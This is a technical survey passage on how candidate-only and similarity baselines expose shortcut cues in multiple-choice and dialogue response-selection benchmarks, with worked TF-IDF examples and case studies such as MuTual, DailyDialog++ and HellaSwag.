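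Joint scoring is also harder for the model, which has to keep track of which text belongs to which letter. Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model. It did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, HellaSwag and the second TruthfulQA, which have at most four options. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, its training loss did not fall, and it scored no better than a constant answer. Someone who had run only DeBERTa might have concluded that those two benchmarks had no shortcuts. A baseline that cannot fit its own training items provides no evidence about the candidates, so the training loss belongs in the report next to the test score. One way to catch this failure is to plant an obvious cue, such as an extra word in every right reply, and check that the model learns to use it.

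Neither design is safe alone, so it makes sense to train both and choose between them on a development set before looking at the test score. Picking the better of two test scores would overstate the baseline's performance.

### A ladder of strength

The weakest baseline uses only length and takes almost no compute. It always picks the longest candidate, or always the shortest if the training items favour that. A stronger one uses a bag of words, which records the words a candidate contains but ignores their order. It could learn, for instance, that a benchmark's distractors contain "never" too often. A small fine-tuned encoder such as BERT or DeBERTa uses word order and captures some of the words' meaning, so it can detect a reply that contradicts itself. The strongest is a large fine-tuned language model, which has more world knowledge and handles long lists of options better.

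Using a stronger model does not always raise the baseline's accuracy much. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues got 70.1% with BERT from the hypotheses alone, only about three points more than Gururangan and colleagues had got with their word-based classifier. Single words and word pairs were enough to reach nearly the same accuracy as BERT.

The simple baselines are worth running even when a strong one is available, because they show what the cue is. The random forest that Brown and colleagues trained on hand-made features takes seconds on an ordinary processor. It scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench with random folds, close to the fine-tuned language model's 42.7, though the two use slightly different scoring. For questions about an object's size, the random forest relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers, for example, vary so little in size that a model can estimate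 one without the video.

A candidate-only baseline should be at least as capable as the systems the benchmark is meant to measure, and ideally it should be the same model with the context removed. If those systems are large language models, a bag-of-words baseline that scores near chance is weak evidence that the candidates contain no shortcuts, because a large model may use cues that a bag of words cannot represent.

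Even then, its score is only a lower bound. Let P be the distribution of right replies in a benchmark and Q the distribution of wrong ones. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of texts, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. When a classifier judges single replies, half of them right and half wrong, the best possible accuracy is

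(1 + TV(P, Q)) / 2

so a classifier with accuracy a shows that TV is at least 2a − 1, sampling error aside. The Story Cloze classifier of Schwartz and colleagues, at 64.5% on single endings, puts TV at 0.29 or more. A better classifier could raise that bound, but no classifier's failure can lower it.

### When a stronger baseline reverses the verdict

HellaSwag asks a system to choose the sensible ending of a short passage from four, and a language model wrote the wrong endings. According to Chandak and colleagues, Chizhov and others found in 2025 that a model prompted with only the endings could answer up to 70% of the questions correctly. Chizhov's team then released GoldenSwag, a corrected subset on which candidate-only prompting does worse. After candidate-only fine-tuning, however, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on the original HellaSwag, so by this test the corrected subset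 leaked more than the original.

Balepur and colleagues checked both versions against a list of rules for writing good test items, and the results suggest a possible reason. The repair cut the share of items with more than one right answer from 18% to 4% and the share with endings of unequal length from 52% to 43%, but grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. An item with two acceptable endings is hard to answer from the endings alone, so removing such items may leave a set where the right ending stands out more. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

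The other results of Chandak and colleagues are easier to compare after adjusting for chance. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score the fine-tuned model closed, calculated as (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance).

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Accuracy from the options alone (%) | Distance covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |
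| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |

MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options for a harder version of MMLU, raising the number of options from four to ten. The baseline scores 41% on MMLU and 39% on MMLU-Pro, but chance is 25% with four options and 10% with ten, so its margin over chance is nearly twice as large on MMLU-Pro. Machine-written distractors seem to be easy for another model to recognise, as GPT-4's hypotheses were in natural language inference. On an imitation of MMLU whose questions and options were all written by a language model, the baseline reached 61%.

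The figure for MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, is striking because the model had neither the image nor the question. It may be somewhat too high, because the researchers pooled the benchmark's standard and vision subsets, which contain the same questions in two formats, and randomly split the test set of any benchmark that had no training set. If the two copies of a question fell into different halves, the model could have memorized the right option.

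### BenchMarker's detector

Fine-tuning gives a score for a whole benchmark and, with cross-validation, for each item, but it needs training data and some engineering. BenchMarker, an auditing toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, uses prompting instead. It gives GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only an item's options, and asks each model to choose an answer and then guess the missing question. It marks the item as suspect if at least two of the three models choose correctly.

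The toolkit then uses a second prompt to ask GPT-5 whether the guessed question matches the real one. It counts only items without a match as having a shortcut, on the reasoning that a model that can reconstruct the question has in effect answered it. On TruthfulQA, a majority answered 83% of the sampled items from the options alone, and the second test cut the flagged share to 6%. On HellaSwag, the figures were 84% and 14%. In a check on 271 items, GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator about the match 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut".

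The first of these two tests is a strong prompted candidate-only baseline. On MMLU, 49% of the sampled items were answered correctly by at least two of the three models, compared with 39% by the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. On SuperGPQA, the figures were 27% and 34%. So frontier models without fine-tuning and a small fine-tuned model each find cues the other misses.

The number of shortcuts detected in a benchmark varies widely with the model used. When Balepur and colleagues ran the whole detector with one model at a time, GPT-5 flagged 31% of HellaSwag, Claude 21% and Gemini 12%. The strictest model also varied by benchmark. On SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, Claude flagged 34%, Gemini 23% and GPT-5 22%. The order of the benchmarks was broadly similar from model to model, but the toolkit takes a vote among models because relying on one rather than another could have multiplied the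 number of shortcuts reported in HellaSwag by two and a half.

A majority vote can still be right by luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least two would be right on 10.4% of items. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, a majority was right on 14% of items, and the detector flagged 4%. A lucky guess will often come with a wrong guess at the question, so it passes the second test as easily as a real shortcut does, and some or all of that 4% could be luck.

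## How is a similarity baseline built, and what does it detect?

A similarity baseline picks a candidate by how closely its text resembles some other text. It usually needs no training on the benchmark, so anyone with the test items can run one in minutes. Researchers use the name for two scorers that detect different things:

- A context-similarity scorer compares each candidate with the conversation and picks the closest. It uses the context only as a source of words or topics, and ignores the order of the messages, who wrote them and whether the reply makes sense.
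- A candidate-similarity scorer compares the candidates with each other and picks the one most like the rest, or the one least like them. It never sees the context, so it is an untrained kind of candidate-only baseline.

If a candidate-similarity scorer beats chance, the candidates alone contain clues to the correct reply. A context-similarity scorer beats chance when correct replies are more similar to their conversations than distractors are, which may be reasonable.

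### Matching words

The usual context-similarity scorer relies on TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives each word t in a text d the weight

w(t, d) = f(t, d) × log(N / n(t))

where f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of conversations in a large collection, and n(t) is the number of those conversations that contain the word. A word that occurs in every conversation gets a weight of zero. The scorer then compares the context c with a candidate r by cosine similarity, summing over all words:

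cos(c, r) = Σ w(t, c) w(t, r) / ( √Σ w(t, c)² × √Σ w(t, r)² )

The result is 0 if the texts share no weighted words and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions. Without the division, long candidates would score higher just because they contain more words, and the baseline would partly measure length.

The invented item from the first section is small enough to score by hand. Suppose Nina's first message is "My flight to Lisbon lands at nine in the evening", Omar's is "The last bus from the airport leaves at half past eight", and Nina's second is "How can I get to the flat, then?" Suppose also that the collection has 1,000 conversations and that the logarithms are to base 10. A word found in 10 conversations then weighs 2, a word found in 100 weighs 1, and a word found in all of them weighs 0. With invented but plausible counts, the weights are:

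| Weight | Words in the conversation | Words in reply A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | flight, Lisbon, lands, airport, flat | taxi, airport, flat, key, neighbour, asleep |
| 1 | nine, evening, last, bus, leaves, half, past, eight | take, leave, case |
| 0 | all others | all others |

The conversation and reply A share "airport" and "flat", so the top of the fraction is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. The squared weights add up to 28 for the conversation and 27 for the reply, so the score is 8 / √(28 × 27), or about 0.29. The replies about the film, the soup and the printer share only "I" or "the" with the conversation and score 0, so the scorer picks A. Plain word counts would give "Try restarting the printer" a score of 0.30, entirely because of "the".

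Suppose one of the distractors is "Just catch the last bus from the airport to the flat". If "catch" weighs 1 and "just" weighs 0, this distractor scores 10 / √(28 × 11), or 0.57, which is higher than reply A's score, although Nina cannot catch that bus. The score also doesn't depend on who is speaking. If reply A began "I could take a taxi", as though Omar were the one landing, its score would stay the same.

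BM25, a formula common in search engines, is closely related to TF-IDF. It treats the context as a search query and the candidate as a document. Each query word that appears in the candidate adds to the score, and rarer words add more. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and BM25 reduces the weights for candidates longer than average. In short replies, where most words occur once, BM25 differs from TF-IDF mainly in how it handles length.

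Cleaning the text can also change the score. In 2015, Lowe and colleagues replaced names, web addresses and system paths in the Ubuntu chats with generic tags. After that, repeating the exact file path from the question raises a reply's score no more than mentioning a different path.

### Matching meaning

Word matching treats "taxi" and "bus" as unrelated. Word vectors avoid this by representing each word as a list of numbers, learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. To compare two texts, a scorer averages the word vectors in each and takes the cosine of the two averages. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2017) used such averages to compare chosen replies with the true ones in *Training End-to-End Dialogue Systems with the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, and interpreted the similarity as a measure of topic rather than correctness.

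A sentence encoder goes further. It is a neural network that turns a whole text into one vector, called an embedding, so word order can affect the result. The choice of encoder makes a large difference. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026), a competition where systems read a short plot summary and decide which of two others tells the more similar story, the off-the-shelf encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 scored 58.5% on 400 items. Another, e5, scored 66.75%, about twice as far above the chance level of 50%. The task is meant to measure similarity, so a high score on it does not reveal a shortcut. But an auditor who ran only MiniLM on a dialogue benchmark could miss a good deal of topical similarity.

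A third encoder, story-emb, scored 63.25%. Its developers built it from e5 to compare stories, yet it did worse than e5. Hatzel and colleagues attribute this to having used story-emb to find the test items, which made the items unusually hard for it. The same can happen in response selection if a benchmark's makers use an encoder to choose distractors, so auditors should include an encoder that was not used to build the benchmark.

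### The last message or the whole conversation

The scorer can compare candidates with the whole conversation or only with its last message. With the last message alone, reply A scores 0.38 instead of 0.29, because "flat" is the only weighted word in Nina's question and no other words lower the score. But if she had asked "What should I do, then?", every candidate would score 0. When Wu and colleagues retrieved candidates with a search engine, they used a compromise, searching with the last message plus the five words from earlier messages that had the highest TF-IDF scores. For Nina's item, this adds "airport" and gives A a score of about 0.34.

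*Learning to Detect Relevant Contexts and Knowledge for Response Selection* (Hua, Feng and colleagues, 2020) bases its model on the assumption that the last message is usually the one most related to the reply, because conversations drift from subject to subject. There is some evidence that adding earlier messages hurts simple scorers. *Weakly-Supervised Neural Response Selection from an Ensemble of Task-Specialised Dialogue Agents* (Saeed, Mai and colleagues, 2020) uses a Japanese system in which seven programs each propose a reply and a selector picks one. The paper's baseline averaged word vectors and chose the reply with the highest cosine similarity to the user's last message, which matched the human evaluators' choice 39.72% of the time. Averaging in earlier messages lowered this to 38.88% when people had written the earlier replies and to 27.77% when the programs had.

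The earlier messages did contain useful information. A neural network trained on vectors from the encoder ELMo scored 40.21% with the last message alone and 65.40% with the earlier messages added, so the averaging must have lost information the network could use. The baseline's scores are harder to interpret because evaluators could accept several replies, which puts chance above one in seven. The scores are also identical to two decimals for three different encoders. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the match is no evidence that the encoder doesn't matter.

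An auditor should also try picking the least similar candidate. If distractors copy phrases from the context, the right reply may be the one that shares the fewest words with the context. With two candidates, a scorer that is right 40% of the time becomes right 60% of the time when reversed. With four, if the most similar candidate is right in only 10% of items, excluding it and guessing among the other three scores 30%, and always picking the least similar might score much more. As with separate and joint scorers, the auditor should use development items to choose between picking the most similar and the least similar candidate.

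### Scores on dialogue benchmarks

On the Ubuntu corpus, TF-IDF compared each candidate with the whole available context. The table gives the original paper's scores for TF-IDF and for an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order. The "recognise or guess" column shows what a scorer would get if it recognised the right reply in 34% of items and guessed in the rest. That share yields 41.0% with ten candidates.

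| Test | Chance (%) | TF-IDF (%) | Recognise or guess (%) | LSTM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 candidates, R@1 | 50 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 87.8 |
| 10 candidates, R@1 | 10 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 60.4 |
| 10 candidates, R@2 | 20 | 54.5 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| 10 candidates, R@5 | 50 | 70.8 | 67.2 | 92.6 |

The fit is rough, but it suggests that word matching is enough to answer about a third of the items and helps only a little with the others. The LSTM's much higher R@5 shows that the remaining items contain cues that a trained model can use.

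Cui and colleagues give a different R@1 for TF-IDF on the Ubuntu corpus, 54.98%, without stating the number of candidates. It matches neither R@1 in the original paper, and Kadlec and colleagues repeat the original figures. The closest original TF-IDF score is an R@2 of 54.5%, so Cui and colleagues may have reported an R@2 as R@1. Their figure could also come from another version of the data, since a later release has longer contexts. The better figure for the original corpus is 41.0%, with ten candidates. Cui and colleagues are still right that word matching works much less well on MuTual, where TF-IDF scored 27.9% and chance is 25%.

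Persona-Chat shows how a similarity baseline can find a specific shortcut and test a fix for it. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), Zhang, Dinan and colleagues gave each crowd worker a persona of about five sentences, such as "I like to ski", and had pairs of workers chat in character. A system then had to pick the true next message from a set that included 19 random distractors, so chance accuracy was 5%. The researchers worried that workers would repeat the persona's wording even when told not to, so their software rejected messages that copied it too plainly, and other workers rewrote every persona without reusing its main words. For example, a line about a father who worked for Ford could become one about a dad in the car industry.

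The precaution against copying was not enough, but rewriting the personas worked. A TF-IDF baseline scored 21.4% without the persona, 41.0% with the original persona added to the conversation, and 20.7% with the rewritten one. Trained models also lost most of the benefit when the personas were rewritten. A memory network, which can pick out relevant persona sentences, rose from 31.8% to 50.9% with the original personas but only to 35.4% with the rewritten ones, so much of the original gain probably came from repeated wording. Rewriting the personas did not remove the overlap between replies and the conversation itself, and the baseline's 21.4% without a persona is still more than four times chance. Adding the other speaker's persona lowered the baseline to 18.1%, another sign that irrelevant text hurts word matching.

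Gunasekara, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2019) ran the response-selection part of the seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge, a research competition. In *DSTC7 Task 1*, they warn that when a test has only two to ten diverse candidates, systems may be "learning to differentiate topics rather than learning dialogue". They did not test this possibility, but it fits the Ubuntu and Persona-Chat scores.

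They responded by raising the number of candidates to 100, which makes it more likely that some random distractors share the conversation's subject. The best system had an R@1 of 64.5% on Ubuntu chats and 21.4% on conversations in which students choose university courses. Almost any distractor in the second set is about courses, so topic is little help in finding the right response. The lower score could also be due to the small amount of training data, 500 conversations, which Yoshino, Hori and colleagues (2019) consider the probable cause in *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7*.

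### Comparing the candidates with each other

A candidate-similarity scorer gives each candidate its average similarity to the others:

m(i) = [ sum of cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) over all j ≠ i ] / (k − 1)

The baseline then picks the candidate with either the highest or the lowest average similarity to the others. For the candidates "Take the bus", "Take the tram", "Take the ferry" and "Ask my sister" from the previous section, plain word counts give any two "Take" replies a cosine of 2/3, and "Ask my sister" a cosine of 0 with each "Take" reply. The averages are 0.44 for each "Take" reply and 0 for "Ask my sister", so picking the lowest average selects the odd one out. The same rule works on the mirror-image item with three "Ask" replies.

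Choosing the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others finds the right reply when the distractors are variations on it. Suppose the right reply is "The train leaves at nine" and the distractors are "The train leaves at ten", "The bus leaves at nine" and "The train arrives at nine". Each distractor differs from the right reply by one word but from the other distractors by two. If similarity is the fraction of the five words that match, the right reply averages 0.8 and each distractor 0.67, so the scorer can pick the right reply from word overlap alone.

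Benchmark makers can create or prevent such patterns without intending to. MuTual's writers based one of the three distractors on the exam's correct answer and the other two on its wrong answers. If answers from the same source kept similar wording, choosing the highest average similarity could narrow four candidates to two. In one DSTC7 test, up to five candidates were paraphrases of the same right reply. The organisers also drew distractors together with their paraphrases. If the distractors had all been unrelated messages, the right replies would have formed the only cluster.

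The method needs at least three candidates. With only two, both scores measure the similarity of the same pair, so they always tie.

### When similarity is a fair cue

Good replies usually stay on topic, so finding on-topic replies is part of the task. One DSTC7 test offered 120,000 candidates. The winning team used a TF-IDF method to cut these to 100 before applying its neural network, and its R@1 was 19.6%, compared with 6.7% for the next best team. Its R@50 was 42.9%, so the filter must have kept the right reply in at least that share of items. A random selection of 100 candidates would have included it in fewer than one item in a thousand.

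Trained models can also rely too little on words shared by the context and the reply. In the 2017 study, Lowe and colleagues found that the LSTM's most common errors included missing key words that the correct reply repeated from the context.

But a good reply need not resemble the conversation. Saeed and colleagues point out that people change the subject or answer in surprising ways and still make sense. Similarity is also more useful for some kinds of conversation than others. In the 2016 study by Lowe and colleagues, paid workers choosing among five candidates scored 74.1% on Twitter conversations and 65.9% on film dialogue. The researchers suggest that tweets are more specific and often share hashtags, whereas film lines are short and generic. They also replaced usernames in the tweets with a placeholder, partly because the same names often recur within a conversation. A matching username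 would have been an easy cue that required little understanding of what people said.

Similarity is therefore a fair cue in a test of whether a system can find relevant replies in a large store. But testing whether a system follows a conversation requires distractors on the same subject. Nina's item would need at least one wrong reply about getting from the airport to the flat.

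## Why does the choice of wrong replies decide which baseline succeeds?

A candidate-only baseline can succeed only if right and wrong replies differ in wording, while a context-similarity baseline can succeed only if they differ in how closely they match the conversation. The source of the wrong replies determines both differences, and the usual ways of shrinking one enlarge the other.

Let P again be the distribution of right replies in a benchmark and Q the distribution of wrong ones. In the simplest case, designers draw the distractors at random from the pool that supplies the right replies, so Q equals P. With k candidates per item, a message appears as a distractor k − 1 times, on average, for each time it appears as the right reply, so its chance of being right is 1/k whatever its wording. No candidate-only model can beat chance on new items of this kind, except by luck.

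The random wrong replies still come from other conversations, though, so only the right reply belongs to its context. To remove that difference, a designer needs distractors that suit each context, which have to come from a writer, a search engine or a language model. These sources are unlikely to produce the same mix of lengths, phrases and subjects as real replies. Q then tends to move away from P, and a candidate-only model can learn to use the difference. Careful balancing can still hold both baselines near chance.

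### Genuine replies on the wrong subject

In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) measured how closely different kinds of distractor match their conversations. They used Sentence-BERT, an encoder, to compare each reply with its context in DailyDialog++, a set of everyday English conversations that includes wrong replies written by people to resemble right ones. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how often a similarity baseline would prefer the right reply to a single distractor, where guessing gives 50%. The estimate is Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)), where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities for right replies, and m₂ and s₂ are those for distractors. It assumes that the similarities are independent and normally distributed.

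| Source of the reply | Average similarity to the context | Right reply preferred (estimate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Random message | 0.078 | 82 |
| Retrieved for its likeness to the right reply | 0.161 | 67 |
| Genuine text with blanks refilled by a language model | 0.207 | 58 |
| Written by a language model around keywords | 0.212 | 57 |
| Written by GPT-3 after human examples | 0.241 | 52 |
| Written by people | 0.242 | 52 |
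| Right reply | 0.256 | – |

A similarity baseline should therefore do well against random distractors and be close to guessing against human-written ones.

Models trained on random distractors pick up the same cue. Gupta and colleagues trained BERT to label replies in DailyDialog++ as right or wrong, on a balanced test where chance was 50%. After training on random distractors only, BERT's accuracy was 89.34% when the wrong replies were random and 77.82% when people had written them. Adding human-written distractors to the training data changed these scores to 88.04% on random distractors and 91.22% on human-written ones, so the human-written distractors were not harder in themselves. (In BERT's rows, the columns for R@1 and mean reciprocal rank seem to be swapped, because mean reciprocal rank can never be lower than R@1.)

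Relying on similarity can push a model below chance. Han, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model*, trained a Korean BERT on random distractors, and it ranked the right reply first among ten in 86.4% of items. They then had annotators write 2,220 test pairs, each with one right reply and one wrong reply based on an error seen in a working chatbot. In one example, the wrong reply agrees that it is far too hot after the other speaker has complained of the cold. The model chose the right reply in only 39.4% of the pairs, where guessing gives 50%. It did worst when the wrong reply repeated an earlier message, choosing the repetition 87% of the time.

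Designers still use random distractors. Cuayáhuitl and Jang (2026), in *A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues*, recorded simulated consultations about dementia, heart failure, shoulder pain and angina. In their selection task, a model reads 5 to 17 turns and picks the doctor's next sentence from 20 options, 19 of them random, so chance is 5%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71.1%, DeepSeek V3 62.7% and GPT-5 mini 49.2%. When the researchers replaced careful transcripts of the patients' speech with error-prone automatic ones, Claude rose to 74.7%, DeepSeek fell to 56.0% and GPT-5 mini rose to 50.5%. They suggest that sentence selection may be less sensitive to noise than expected. A topic shortcut would also explain most of this, because a garbled transcript still shows whether the patient is talking about a shoulder or about memory. A similarity baseline could help distinguish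 these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

In the same benchmark, the way wrong options are chosen could still help a candidate-only model. The 19 wrong options come from a list of unique sentences that doctors said, so each sentence is listed once, however often doctors used it. Right answers come from the consultations, where stock questions recur. With 1,062 items and 7,987 unique sentences, a given sentence appears as a wrong option about 2.5 times on average. If it were also the right answer in ten items, it would be right in about four of every five appearances, instead of one in twenty. A trained candidate-only model could learn to favour such sentences. How much this would help depends on how often the doctors repeated themselves, which Cuayáhuitl and Jang do not report.

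Filtering can have a similar effect. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced DailyDialog++, which leaves short messages out of its random distractors because a reply like "Okay" fits almost any conversation. If only the distractors had been filtered, any very short candidate would have been correct. The researchers avoided this by also telling the people who wrote the correct replies not to be brief.

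Even after the filtering, annotators who checked 500 random distractors confirmed only 95% as wrong. *Improving Multi-Turn Response Selection Models with Complementary Last-Utterance Selection by Instance Weighting* (2020) describes the same problem in training data, where a randomly chosen message may happen to answer the last one. If each distractor has an independent 5% chance of being acceptable, 37% of items with nine distractors would contain at least one acceptable distractor, as would 62% of items with nineteen. Acceptable distractors lower the best score a model can get by following the conversation, but they don't help a candidate-only model, because they come from the same pool as the other distractors.

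### MuTual and the missing conversation

Cui and colleagues designed MuTual, a dialogue benchmark based on English listening exams, to defeat word matching, and they succeeded. A writer cut off each exam conversation after the clues to the answer had appeared, then turned the exam's choices into replies. Writers were encouraged to copy phrases from the conversation into the wrong replies. This evened out the overlap, so that the conversation contains 9.98% of the words in right replies and 10.63% of those in wrong ones. TF-IDF scored 27.9%, little better than chance (25%), given that guessing on the 886 test items has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

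The writers also had a rule that should have prevented a candidate-only model from succeeding. Every wrong reply had to make sense by itself and be wrong only in the context of the conversation, and two inspectors discarded items whose answer they doubted. But a reply can make sense and still be an unusual thing to say, or show signs that it was written to be wrong.

When Cui and colleagues deleted the conversations at test time, RoBERTa's performance fell from 71.3% to 43.7% when it scored the candidates separately, and from 68.6% to 47.7% when it compared them. Scores also fell steadily as they deleted more of each conversation, starting with the earliest messages. They took this as evidence of "the importance of each utterance and the quality of the dataset", reasoning that scores would not fall this way if the benchmark could be solved without the conversation.

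Measuring from chance supports the opposite reading. A system that can't see the conversation should score 25% on a test of following conversations. The separate version scored 46.3 points above chance with the conversation and 18.7 points above chance without it, keeping 40% of its margin. The joint version scored 43.6 points above chance with the conversation and 22.7 without it, keeping 52%. About half of the joint version's margin over chance on MuTual therefore did not require the conversation.

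Both readings describe the fall correctly, but it shows only that the models used the context. The dataset's quality depends on how far above chance the scores remained, and MuTual does poorly on that measure. The replies alone may well give away more than these scores show, since RoBERTa had trained with the conversations. Shuffling the messages also lowered the joint version's accuracy by only 3.8%, so even the part of the score that depends on the conversation depends little on the order of the messages.

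Cui and colleagues did not investigate what gives the right replies away, but one of their published items suggests a possible explanation. A customer asks for two concert tickets and is told they cost $9 altogether. The right reply asks whether each ticket is $4.50. One wrong reply requests a $9 refund, another asks whether the total should be $4.50, and the third offers to pay $2 more. All four make sense in some conversation, but customers check prices more often than they volunteer extra money. A language model trained on a lot of dialogue could favour the right reply for that reason alone.

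A second cue could be the similarity between the right reply and the distractor based on the same exam choice. A joint model that always identified this pair and guessed between the two would score 50%, close to RoBERTa's 47.7%. But the version that scores each candidate separately can't compare replies and still reached 43.7%, so most of the leak probably lies in the individual replies.

A designer who had run only the similarity baseline would have concluded that MuTual had no obvious shortcut. Copying phrases from the context into the wrong replies made similarity a poor guide to the correct one, but the same writing process left cues that TF-IDF is not designed to detect.

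### Two writing tasks in DailyDialog++

Sai and colleagues had annotators write up to five further right replies for each of 19,071 contexts, with instructions to avoid stock phrases and use at least eight to ten words. In a separate task, annotators wrote five wrong replies for each of 11,429 of those contexts. The wrong replies had to reuse words from the conversation or include related words, such as synonyms and antonyms. In one conversation, a speaker says that push-ups are a piece of cake. One right reply is "Watch me do it", and one wrong reply asks whether the other person would like a piece of cake before going to the gym.

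In Sai and colleagues' data, right replies average 10.13 words and wrong ones 13.8. The wrong replies are probably longer because fitting borrowed words into an unrelated sentence takes more words than answering someone. In the Story Cloze test, where Schwartz and colleagues could pick the right ending from its style, right and wrong endings differed in length by less than a third of a word on average. The 3.7-word gap looks like a much stronger cue, but its strength also depends on how much the lengths vary, which Sai and colleagues do not report.

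Sai and colleagues trained several models to tell right replies from wrong ones, varying the wrong replies used in training. The table gives the models' accuracy, where chance is 50%. RUBER-Large is a recurrent neural network, BERT+DNN is a small classifier on top of BERT's word vectors, and DEB is a version of BERT that they first trained on 727 million context-reply pairs from Reddit.

| Model | Distractors in training | Tested on random (%) | Tested on human-written (%) |
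|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER-Large | random | 82.35 | 68.94 |
| RUBER-Large | human-written | 63.99 | 90.49 |
| RUBER-Large | both | 79.91 | 86.54 |
| BERT+DNN | random | 74.67 | 60.14 |
| BERT+DNN | human-written | 60.49 | 87.67 |
| BERT+DNN | both | 73.87 | 86.61 |
| DEB | random | 88.29 | 66.75 |
| DEB | human-written | 86.24 | 82.04 |
| DEB | both | 88.67 | 92.65 |

The second row is hard to explain if RUBER-Large had learned to follow conversations. A person who can reject a wrong reply that reuses the speaker's own words can easily reject one about an unrelated subject. RUBER-Large reliably rejected replies that reused the speaker's words but did little better than guessing on unrelated ones, so it must have learned something specific to the human-written distractors.

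One possible shortcut is length. Random distractors are replies from other conversations, and there is no reason to expect these to be longer than right replies. A model that had learned to reject long replies would therefore do well on the human-written distractors but accept most of the random ones. Another possible shortcut is a reversed similarity cue. The writers had to reuse words from the conversation, so a model could learn to treat copied words as a sign of a wrong reply. This would also fail on random distractors, because they don't copy words from the conversation.

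A reply-only classifier could distinguish between these explanations, because deleting the conversation removes a copying cue but leaves a length cue. An artifact in the replies is a likely explanation of the crossover, but it remains untested because no published study appears to have trained such a classifier on DailyDialog++.

Two other results fit the idea that the cue is simple. RUBER-Large and BERT+DNN both beat DEB on human-written distractors after training on these alone, although DEB was far better prepared for dialogue. When Sai and colleagues added only 500 human-written distractors to DEB's random ones, the share of human-written distractors it recognised rose from 45.6% to 70.85%. Training on 500 examples can teach a model a pattern of wording but rarely a new kind of reasoning. The gain could also have come from DEB becoming stricter in general, since it started to reject slightly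 more correct replies.

In the table, DEB kept a high score on random distractors after training on human-written ones, probably because its Reddit training had already used hundreds of millions of random distractors. A model that passes both tests after mixed training may still be using shortcuts. It could reject some replies for being off topic and others for being long or full of copied words, without ever working out what the speakers meant.

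Newer language models can easily reject these distractors without any training on the dataset. In *DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 judged the replies in DailyDialog++ and recognised 97.4% of the human-written wrong replies as wrong, but only 80.43% of the right ones as right. GPT-4 had not learned the dataset's length gap, so it may have relied on obvious mismatches in topic, such as a question about cake in reply to a remark about push-ups. Most of its errors were unusual but acceptable replies that it judged wrong.

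### Warnings in CHARPEVAL

Benchmark designers now notice some of these problems themselves. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARPEVAL*, hired two annotators to write five distractors for each of 2,160 items. A model reads a conversation and a short passage of facts and picks the reply that answers the user from the passage. In their example, the user wants to start baking bread, and the passage lists the ingredients of both cake and bread. Each distractor has a set flaw:

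- It gives the wrong fact from the passage, here the ingredients for cake.
- It gives information that the passage does not contain.
- It states a common fact about the right subject, such as a dictionary-style definition of bread.
- It states a common fact about another subject in the passage, such as the occasions on which people serve cake.
- It is an idiom or stock phrase, here "The best thing since sliced bread."

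Ghaddar and colleagues decided against showing all six candidates together because the candidates give hints about each other. In the bread example, the right reply and two distractors begin with "Well," so a model could discard the other three and guess among those left, raising its expected score from 17% to 33%. They instead score each candidate separately, by the probability a language model assigns it given the conversation.

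Scoring each reply separately prevents the tested models from comparing candidates, but the hints remain in the data, and a model shown the full list could use them. Separate scoring also leaves cues within single replies. A classifier could learn from other items that idioms and encyclopaedia sentences are never right, which would make two or three of the five distractors useless. Ghaddar and colleagues don't report a candidate-only baseline, which would show whether this happens.

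Models chose some distractors far more often than others. On the harder items, Qwen2.5-72B, one of the best models tested, chose the right reply in 48% of cases, the wrong fact from the passage in 33%, and information from outside the passage in 1%. Llama 2 7B without instruction training scored below chance, at 10.4%, and chose the wrong fact 61% of the time. Much like MuTual's copied phrases, the wrong fact matches the given text and is wrong only as an answer to the question. It is the main reason similarity baselines fail on this benchmark.

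### Distractors from language models

Paying people to write wrong replies is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to produce on-topic ones automatically. Gupta and colleagues designed two, both for training data. In the mask-and-fill method, a program takes the right reply, a message from the conversation or a retrieved reply and blanks out at least two stretches of it. A language model based on GPT-2 then fills the blanks as though the text belonged to a different conversation. To avoid restoring the original meaning, the program forbids the deleted words and makes the most closely related words a hundred times less likely. For example, when someone asks a hotel guest about their stay, the method can turn a reply about enjoying the stay into one about enjoying "the marriage".

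The keyword-guided method takes only one to three words from the conversation. A language model then writes a reply to some other conversation, which must include those words or, in one version, words related to them. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which the model received the word "license" and wrote "We will bring our license and documents."

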